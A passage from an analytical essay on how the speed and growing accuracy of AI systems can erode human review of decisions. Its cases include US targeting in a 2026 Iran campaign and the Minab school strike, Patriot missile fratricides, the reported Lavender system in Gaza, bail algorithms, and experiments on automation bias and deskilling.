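The published strike counts fit all three cases. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drew on former military officials and others familiar with the campaign. Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets that the United States has compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and people normally review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. The first-day total, which had the most preparation behind it, is therefore poor evidence of how fast people approved targets that AI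 had just found.

Operators probably had less time to check targets once the campaign was under way, since a missile launcher that has just moved can't have gone through weeks of checks at its new location. The campaign averaged about 342 targets a day over 38 days, but nobody has published how many were new. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, as saying that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small", though this is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

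The average time spent per target would also be a poor measure of the quality of the review. An officer can spend ten minutes on each of a hundred targets and still miss the one that needed further checking. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that in Britain a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. To judge whether approval was nominal, an investigator would need to know who checked each target, what they could see and how often they refused.

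The public record includes strike counts for the campaign but no error rate. Air Force Times reports that in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven's accuracy in identifying objects was roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. Those figures cover an older version of Maven and only one of its tasks, so they can't be used as an error rate for the campaign.

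Fast targeting has not settled the war either. The Washington Institute notes that Cooper considered the military objectives achieved in under 40 days. O'Connor writes that by July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. But in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few oil tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein argues that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. We can't tell from one war how a slower campaign would have gone, but by summer a shortage of useful targets seems to have mattered more than the time needed to list them.

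### Warnings that reached cockpits in seconds

The clearest gain from speed alone was in warning aircrews about threats. On the first day of the war, the Air Force's special operations command realised that some of its drones and other aircraft were at risk. The intelligence that could protect them was Top Secret, and people needed 20 to 30 minutes to pass it to a crew. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the command, told Air Force Times (2026) that nine people using AI "bots" could convert the data to a lower classification and get it to the aircraft in two to three seconds.

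The tool delivered warnings 400 to 900 times faster without improving the judgment behind them. A drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 100 to 150 kilometres in 20 to 30 minutes, so a warning that takes that long may arrive after the drone has flown over the threat. Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool saved many aircraft. That assessment comes from the officer whose team built the tool, but it is plausible that faster warnings would save aircraft.

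The command also moved people from working in the process to supervising it "on the loop". This is risky because the bots have to select which details a crew may see. However, a false alarm in a cockpit usually causes a detour, while a false entry on a target list can lead to a strike on civilians, so the same increase in speed is much easier to accept for warnings than for attacks.

### The strike on the school in Minab

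On the first day of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults.

The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that video from the same day shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the adjacent naval base, and that experts thought photographs of missile fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States was the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. In March, The New York Times (2026) and other outlets reported that a preliminary military inquiry had also found the United States responsible, and had found that the error may have come from outdated targeting data.

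The US government has not published its findings. In July the Associated Press (2026) noted that the administration had not directly accepted blame. President Trump acknowledged in an interview that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but he also suggested without evidence that images of the missile fragments could be AI-generated. An investigating officer reportedly gave Central Command a first version of the report in April. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to hold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections. O'Connor wrote on November 26 that the findings were still unreleased.

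Satellite images show that the school and the base were part of one compound in 2013, which could be how the error began. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A separate surveillance tool reportedly picked up the change, but its findings never reached the target database. In a July letter to the defence secretary, US senator Kaine (2026) cited reports that an analyst had questioned the site's status as early as 2019 but that the military kept revalidating it as a target.

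The most serious allegation is that, in the days before the war, senior commanders approved strikes despite warnings in the targeting software that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Three anonymous sources told CNN about the warnings. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders bypassed them, which two of the sources attributed to "expediency". The sources also said the military had not ordered a standard intelligence review of the strike, which analysts would normally have begun at once. A US official replied that the separate investigation took the place of that review, and that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

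These accounts are detailed and fit the satellite images, but they come from people whose names and positions are unknown. Some may want to shift blame from the agencies that supplied the data to the commanders who used it. Only the full report, or the records behind it, could confirm who saw the warnings and what they did next.

### Haste, old data or bad judgment

An up-to-date database would probably have prevented the strike even in a rush, because planners remove a site from the target list once they know it is a school. Reviewers who had a month but only the old file would have had little reason to object. Old data was therefore the basic failure. It had gone uncorrected for about ten years, which the speed of the opening attack can't explain.

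Haste may explain why the last safeguard failed. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. Commanders could have removed or delayed the targets that had not been rechecked, but if CNN's sources are right, they accepted the risk of striking them. That was a poor decision as well as a hurried one, especially for a fixed building, which planners could have checked at any time and struck later.

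The reviewing system may also have had fewer people whose job was to object. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut a civilian-protection programme against the advice of senior officers, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). It is unknown whether the programme's staff would have caught the error in Minab. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that the United States had not cross-checked this target with the Israeli military, which removed another chance to notice the school.

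### What part AI may have played

Accounts disagree about AI's part in the strike. O'Connor summarises press reports that blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. Klare writes that the school was on a target list that AI generated without adequate human supervision, but calls AI's role unclear and human error the most likely cause. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be to blame, and Albergotti's sources said the same more firmly.

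The evidence suggests that AI did not discover the site and propose it as a new target. The compound had been in the database for well over ten years, and Kaine's letter refers to preselected lists. But Maven could still have moved the site up the list, matched it with a missile or presented it in a way that made the old entry look current. No published evidence shows whether it did any of this.

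If the software displayed a warning and commanders overrode it, they did so because acting on it would have slowed them down. That failure would also differ from the usual picture of automation bias, in which people trust a machine's advice too much.

AI may have contributed indirectly by making it possible to prepare more strikes than people could properly check. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that relying on machine outputs could "short-circuit" human review. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 raised a similar concern, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This explanation of Minab is plausible, but it would need evidence that AI increased the number of first-day targets or shortened their review. Militaries also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the overwhelmed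 crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

AI might have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that comparing old and new satellite images, or searching the internet, could have revealed the school, and cites a Reuters finding that the school appeared in Iranian business listings. The military had software for comparing images, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for a check. The Decoder describes a proposal to check targets automatically against services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

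Such a check would help only if the software looked beyond the military's own database, because a faster search of that database would still have returned the naval base at Minab. Someone would also have to resolve the software's warnings before a strike. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions.

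## How speed weakens human control

Nobody has published how long people spent checking each target in the Iran campaign. Other cases have left better records, and they help to test the argument that speed alone can take decisions out of human hands:

1. A person needs some minimum time to review a machine's proposal.
2. The situation changes, or new proposals arrive, faster than that.
3. Waiting for the review is costly.
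4. The organisation therefore drops the review, moves it to an earlier stage or keeps it only as a formality.

A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, made this case. Its author adds that a reviewer who repeats the machine's analysis uses up most of the time the machine saved, while one who doesn't can catch only the obvious errors. *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments* (Galetta, De Simone and Franco, 2026) similarly concludes that AI moves people from working out options to validating the machine's. That conclusion is based on themes in 388 academic, military and institutional sources, not on measurements of reviewers at work.

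### One urgent decision or too many decisions

Premise 2 covers two problems with different remedies. One is that a system may react too quickly for a person to intervene in a single decision. If a ship's gun fires two seconds after its radar detects a missile, and an officer needs ten seconds to check the radar picture, the officer can't prevent a mistaken shot. Adding more officers wouldn't help, because each would still need ten seconds.

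High volume can leave too little time for each decision even when none is urgent. Suppose that software in a benefits office recommends stopping 3,000 people's payments. Every case could wait until next month, but if five clerks have to clear the list in an eight-hour day, they have 48 seconds for each. More clerks or a later deadline would solve the problem. The number of people an office needs to keep up is

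reviewers = proposals per hour × hours per review

The Air Force's DASH-2 trial shows how quickly review work adds up. AI tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff wrote three in about 16 minutes. The table assumes that a proper review takes two minutes per plan.

| Who writes the plans | Plans reviewed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Staff write three | None | 16 minutes |
| Staff write three | All three | 22 minutes |
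| AI writes ten | All ten | 20 minutes |
| AI writes ten | Three | 6 minutes |
| AI writes ten | None | 8 seconds |

Reviewing all ten machine plans takes longer than the staff needed to write three themselves. Reviewing only three still saves most of the time, but someone or something has to pick them. If the software picks them by its own ranking, it rejects seven plans that no person has seen. If the tool kept writing at the same rate, it would produce 4,500 plans an hour, and reviewing them all would take 150 people.

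No single operation needs 4,500 plans. Plans are alternatives, so a flaw in one that nobody uses does no harm. A large number of proposals is more dangerous when all of them take effect, as with a list of targets or of people who will lose their benefits.

Software can also shorten the review itself. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a test in which reviewers checked whether the documents in debt cases met the legal requirements for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded. An AI assistant cut their time by 24% to 34%, depending on the requirement, although the savings on two requirements could have been due to chance. Reviewers also made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed when they used the assistant. A reviewer who saves 34% of the time on each case can handle about 50% more cases. That would absorb a moderate rise in volume, but not one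 on the scale of DASH-2.

### One minute to decide

The American Patriot air defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

On March 22 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery seemed to be the target, and its crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent a radio signal asking the aircraft to identify itself, got no reply and fired. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the system would probably have reclassified the plane if the crew had waited, because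 the plane's flight path was changing.

The short deadline clearly mattered, but the inquiry found many other causes. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the airspace, and they lacked the codes for a second identification check. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little time spent on false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the battery's crew had followed the rules.

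Commanders then tried to create time for a second look. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, explains how this failed in April. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Since the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

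Central Command's investigation attributed more of the error to people. It found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). Whichever account is right, the standby rule gave the officer a chance to intervene, but the officer either didn't know or didn't remember what the order would do.

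Patriot performed well at its main job, stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting. Patriot engaged all nine, and none caused damage. But it also engaged two coalition aircraft by mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so the error rate was one per 20,500 sorties. Measured against Patriot's 11 engagements, it was two in 11. A crew that trusts Patriot because it rarely misidentifies passing aircraft can therefore badly overestimate how often its alarms are right.

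The board concluded that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not skies with many friendly planes. It recommended giving operators more control. However, more control can leave too little time to fire. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives before crews could get permission, so the order made Patriot effectively unusable. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot would have had to stop. Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo, because operators who tried to approve each shot could be overwhelmed.

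Long quiet periods make a short deadline worse. An American general described the crews' work to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert for that long, and an operator who has only been watching spends part of that minute working out what is happening before starting the review.

A similar mistake in December 2024 shows that a chain of command can be too slow even when people make the original error. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts how the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two friendly F/A-18s within about a minute. The first missile hit its target, whose crew ejected, and the second passed a plane-length or two behind the other jet. Someone on the radio had asked the ship to stop shooting, but the officer on watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The Navy blamed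 faulty identification and communications equipment, rushed training and a series of missteps.

A quick, mistaken shot does not by itself show that automation was at fault. When three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait in March 2026, early explanations pointed to ground-based air defences. Later reports suggested that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired on them by mistake, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*.

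### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known allegation about volume concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) draws on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the software marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants whom the army could bomb. They also said that during the first weeks of the war, officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind each name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, only to confirm that the target was a man.

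The officers said they knew that about 10% of the names were errors. If that rate held for the whole list, the system had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking for women would have caught some of those errors, but it would have missed all the wrongly marked men.

The Israeli army rejects this account. In its 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It denied using AI to identify militants and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the army again denied letting AI select targets in October 2026, this time in response to the documentary *NAZA*. The army also said the film had used evidence from staff who were not fully qualified to testify, according to *NAZA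 used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (Shapiro, 2026).

Neither side's account is easy to check. Fortune (2024) could not verify what the officers said, and *NAZA* is not fully independent evidence because Abraham co-directed it. The army's reply establishes what its rules required but gives no review times or refusal rates. Even if the rules required an independent examination, an officer could have spent only 20 seconds on it. The two sides also contradict each other about what the software did, and outsiders would need the army's records to settle that.

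If the testimony is accurate, a simple shortage of hours does not explain the 20 seconds. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* (2024) reports that the officer handled dozens of targets a day. Fifty targets at 20 seconds each take about 17 minutes. A hundred officers working 12-hour days could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 names in a little over two weeks. The army may not have had a hundred suitable people to spare, but the calculation casts doubt on another Israeli source's claim, repeated in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

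Many decisions in war are less urgent than they look, which is a serious objection to the argument from speed. Whether someone belongs to an armed group seldom changes within an hour, so officers could have checked it days before a strike. They have to check where the person is, and who else is in the building, at the last moment. Abraham's sources described separate software that signalled when a marked man had entered his family's home. An army can therefore take plenty of time to check membership even if the later check has to be quick.

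The officers attributed the hurry to pressure from above. Before the war, several people had discussed each target and a legal adviser had approved it. Officers told the Guardian that once the war began, their superiors shouted at them to bring more targets, and one officer said that another 36,000 were always waiting. Ben Daniel's opinion article *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) recounts a newspaper report that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, two days into the war, why the air force had hit 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff reportedly answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By the 35th day, the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

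+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* argues that rapid target generation creates a need for rapid authorisation. That need arises only if commanders insist on using targets as fast as the software supplies them. They could also have shortened the target list, since one officer said its length depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence institute, attributes the hurried checks to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure for quantity and fatigue. On this reading, the software supplied a large number of targets, but commanders decided how little time to spend checking each one.

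### How people review under time pressure

Experiments outside the military give some idea of how time pressure affects careful reviewers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a test in which 28 pathology professionals assessed cases with advice from AI, sometimes under time pressure. Their score for reliance on the advice rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it, a modest difference but probably not due to chance. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

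Other experiments have had different results. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, summarises one by Rastogi and colleagues in which people given more time were more likely to abandon their first answer for the AI's. In another experiment, people under time pressure answered faster when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a view than when they saw it afterwards, with about the same accuracy.

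One possible explanation is that hurried people tend to stay with whatever answer they start from, because they don't have time to be persuaded out of their own view or to doubt a machine's answer they saw first. The experiments differ too much to confirm this. If it is true, hurried reviewers who work through a queue of machine proposals would be prone to accept mistaken ones, because they always see the machine's answer first.

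Reliance also measures error detection only indirectly, because moving towards advice improves a person's answer when the advice is good. A more direct test would be to plant known errors in a stream of machine proposals, vary the review time from ten seconds to ten minutes per proposal, and count the errors reviewers catch and the good proposals they wrongly reject. An organisation could base a minimum review time on those results, but not on the two minutes assumed for the DASH-2 plans.

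### Limits set in advance

People who can't keep up with a machine can still decide beforehand when it must stop. Exchanges do this with automatic trading halts, so nobody has to notice a fall, work out its cause and react in time. During the 2010 flash crash, a safeguard paused trading in the main American share-index futures contract for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned, and the contract's price soon began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling, and US regulators later introduced automatic pauses for those as well. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index now stops all American share trading for 15 minutes.

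A financial exchange can usually halt trading briefly with little harm, but armies have no equivalent. Limits set in advance for weapons have to restrict what one side's own system may do.

Such limits are only as good as the foresight of the people who write them. A slow language model wrote instructions that made a faster one better at video games, but it could study those games first. Patriot's classification criteria were also written in advance, yet a friendly plane returning home still matched them. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, routes that would help protect returning aircraft from their own side's missiles. Limits can also be too coarse. Hawley complained that automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. A finer setting might let the system fire by itself during a mass attack but require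 approval when it detects a single object.

Review can also come after the decision if people can undo the result. Computer security is a good candidate for later review because its deadlines are shrinking. According to an industry tracker cited by The Cipher Brief, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that exploits it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A company that takes two days to approve a repair will often be too late. It could let software repair an isolated system at once and have an engineer check the work the next morning and reverse it if necessary. Nobody can reverse an air strike, so reviewing one afterward can only help to prevent the next mistake.

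### What happens to the time that AI saves

AI can also give people more time to deliberate, for example when software confirms a missile launch sooner. They get this extra time when an outside event sets the deadline and the number of decisions stays the same.

In an office that sets its own pace, managers can use up the time software saves by assigning more cases. Suppose an analyst has an hour for each case and spends 55 minutes gathering evidence and five minutes weighing it. If software gathers the evidence almost instantly, the analyst can weigh it for nearly an hour. But if managers then assign 12 cases an hour, the analyst is back to five minutes each, and now knows less about every case because the software did the reading. Limiting the caseload when the software arrives would prevent this, but the organisation would have to give up some of the extra output it probably bought the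 software to get.

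## How better machine judgment weakens human control

An analyst who has a full hour for every case can still end up approving whatever the software proposes. If the software is usually right and the analyst can't tell when it is wrong, refusing its advice tends to do harm. The argument has four steps:

1. On average, the system chooses better than the person who reviews it.
2. The reviewer can't reliably tell the system's errors from good choices that look strange.
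3. Overriding the system therefore tends to make results worse.
4. People and institutions notice this and learn to defer.

Step 2 matters as much as step 1, because someone can be worse at a task and still be good at catching errors in it. For example, a proofreader who could never write a novel can find the spelling mistakes in one.

### Five days for each move

Correspondence chess shows that better machine judgment can weaken human control even when people have time to think. Players have about five days per move on average and may consult chess programs. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, the correspondence champion Jon Edwards recalls that players once relied mainly on printed books and that the games were exciting and competitive. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, and as late as 1996 Edwards won a major tournament with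 nine more wins than losses. In recent world championship finals, almost every game has ended in a draw.

The draws suggest that people contribute little, since a player who could regularly improve on the program's choices would presumably win now and then. They aren't proof, because two perfect players might also draw every game. When the program recommends a move that looks wrong, the player can study it for days, but usually has no better way to check it than to let a program run longer.

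### What an override is worth

Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and a person reviews each one. The reviewer catches 80% of the bad decisions and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. If the software errs in 30% of cases, the reviewer rejects 240 of the 300 bad decisions and 70 of the 700 good ones, so 240 of the 310 rejections are correct.

Suppose the software improves until it errs in only 3% of cases, as the best tool did in the Air Force's DASH-3 trial. Out of 1,000 decisions, 30 are now bad. The reviewer is as skilled as before and rejects 24 of those 30, along with 97 of the 970 good ones, so only 24 of the 121 rejections are right.

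This doesn't mean that the organisation should stop the reviews. Whether they pay depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If the software's error rate is e, the reviewer catches a share c of bad decisions and wrongly rejects a share w of good ones, review reduces total costs when

cost of a missed error / cost of a wrongful rejection > (1 − e) × w / (e × c)

At an error rate of 3%, the right-hand side is 97/24, or about four.

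| Software's error rate | Bad decisions caught | Good decisions rejected | Share of rejections that are right | Review pays if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% | 0.3 wrongful rejections |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 1.1 wrongful rejections |
| 3% | 24 | 97 | 20% | 4 wrongful rejections |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% | 12 wrongful rejections |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 99.9 | 0.8% | 125 wrongful rejections |

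If software decides which hospital patients can go home, a reviewer who wrongly rejects a discharge keeps the patient in bed for an extra night, but one who misses a mistaken discharge may let a patient die. Review is then worth having even if the software's error rate is only 0.1%. If the software chooses which advertisement to show, review probably stopped being worthwhile long before the error rate fell that low.

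A manager who looks only at the share of rejections that are right will draw the wrong conclusion about the hospital. The 97 patients who stayed for no reason will complain, but nobody can see the harm the other 24 avoided. The reviewer will face pressure to reject less often, even though the reviews save lives.

The calculation leaves out the reviewer's wages and assumes that a correct decision replaces every bad one the reviewer catches. It also assumes that the reviewer stays equally good at catching errors as the software improves, which is probably too optimistic because the obvious errors tend to disappear first. If the reviewer catches only 40% of the errors that remain at the 3% rate, a missed error has to cost eight times as much as a wrongful rejection before review is worthwhile.

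A second reviewer can make overrides more accurate. If another reviewer with the same skills checks only the 121 rejections, and a rejection stands only when both agree, about 19 correct rejections and ten wrongful ones remain. About two-thirds of the overrides are then right. But this works only if the two reviewers make different mistakes, and people with the same training may find the same good choices strange.

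### Whether people make good systems worse

The broadest evidence on step 3 comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses each difference in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

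The meta-analysis "When combinations of humans and AI are useful" found that teams of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When the AI was the stronger partner, teams did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. When the person was stronger, teams did better than the person alone by 0.46.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. If this hypothesis is right, human reviewers become less useful as they fall behind the machine.

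The average loss may partly reflect the older systems in the sample. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2022–23 studies alone showed no overall effect. But the loss has reappeared in research on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse the newer experiments, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, teams did worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.35.

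The agents may have missed studies or miscopied figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. In this newer set, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, but it suggests that having a person approve or reject a complete machine decision may be a poor way to use either.

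*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Most of that lead disappeared when a physician made the final decision, even though each physician had an hour for up to six cases.

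### Judges who override

At bail hearings in one US city, an algorithm estimated how likely each defendant was to commit misconduct if released before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges were experienced and had real authority to refuse. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

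*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, estimates how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at each judge's own release rate. Using the same rate separates a judge's accuracy from leniency. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it did, and most of those judges made overrides no better than random.

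The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm did not have, which survey answers suggest included drug use. The weaker judges were more easily swayed by irrelevant events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released fewer of the unrelated defendants they saw next.

These results support step 3 for most judges, but they count against step 4. The judges kept overriding the algorithm even though overriding it usually made them less accurate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, finds little sign that judges rely on such tools too much. It cites work by Stevenson and Doleac in which a tool's recommendations became less influential over time. But judges are unusually independent and hard to punish for ignoring software. A claims handler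 whose manager counts overrides is in a weaker position to ignore it.

Machine judgment isn't always better than human judgment in court. In the first randomised trial of a tool that gives judges recommendations in real hearings, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, and access to the tool did not significantly change their error rates. A further analysis found that the tool's recommendations would have misclassified more defendants than the judges did, so it was reasonable for judges not to defer to it.

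### Deserved deference and automation bias

People may approve a system's output because the system has a better record on similar cases, which is deserved deference, or because they overlook evidence against the output, which is automation bias. A supervisor sees the same approval in both cases, but the causes and remedies differ. An experiment on identifying aircraft shows that automation bias also occurs with poor systems.

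Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice would be right, so the "AI" was no more accurate than chance.

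People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The figure rose to 25% among people with moderate experience and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge encourages overconfidence in AI. However, changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was right. The average participant also had little reason to trust a first guess, having got barely half of the practice rounds right.

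In a later version, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured mistakes directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer in the easier rounds, where the participant could check the advice against the picture.

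| Response when the AI disagreed | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected a correct answer | 44.4% | 45.1% |

When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. Training may explain the gap, but the study can't establish that. The cadets took part three years after the public did, and they have not yet used such a system in combat.

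Both groups rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. Rejecting good advice can be just as dangerous. Kahn and colleagues write that the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected its output and shot the plane down.

Participants in these experiments had not seen a system succeed many times, so the results are weak evidence of how people treat one they have used for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Similarly, in an experiment with recruiters, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* found that those who received lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their own performance. Dell'Acqua concluded that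 people and AI may sometimes get the best results together when the AI is worse.

Justified deference to an AI system can turn into automation bias. A reviewer who is right to trust the system in most cases may stop looking for evidence of an exception. Training can teach reviewers to keep looking, but it can't remove the reason to defer. Even a reviewer who judges the system's reliability perfectly will defer more often as the system improves.

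### Loss of skill

Reviewers who always work with a machine may also get worse at the task and so less able to spot the machine's errors. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies done by 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the following three months, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Differences in patients or season might explain some of the drop.

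A larger trial in Norway did not show the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
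|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting. The experienced doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so they had little reason to rely on it. With only 13 doctors, the trial can't rule out a modest loss, and neither study covers someone who has worked with AI for ten years. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible addition to the argument, but the evidence for it is mixed.

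### The claim that people degrade fast systems

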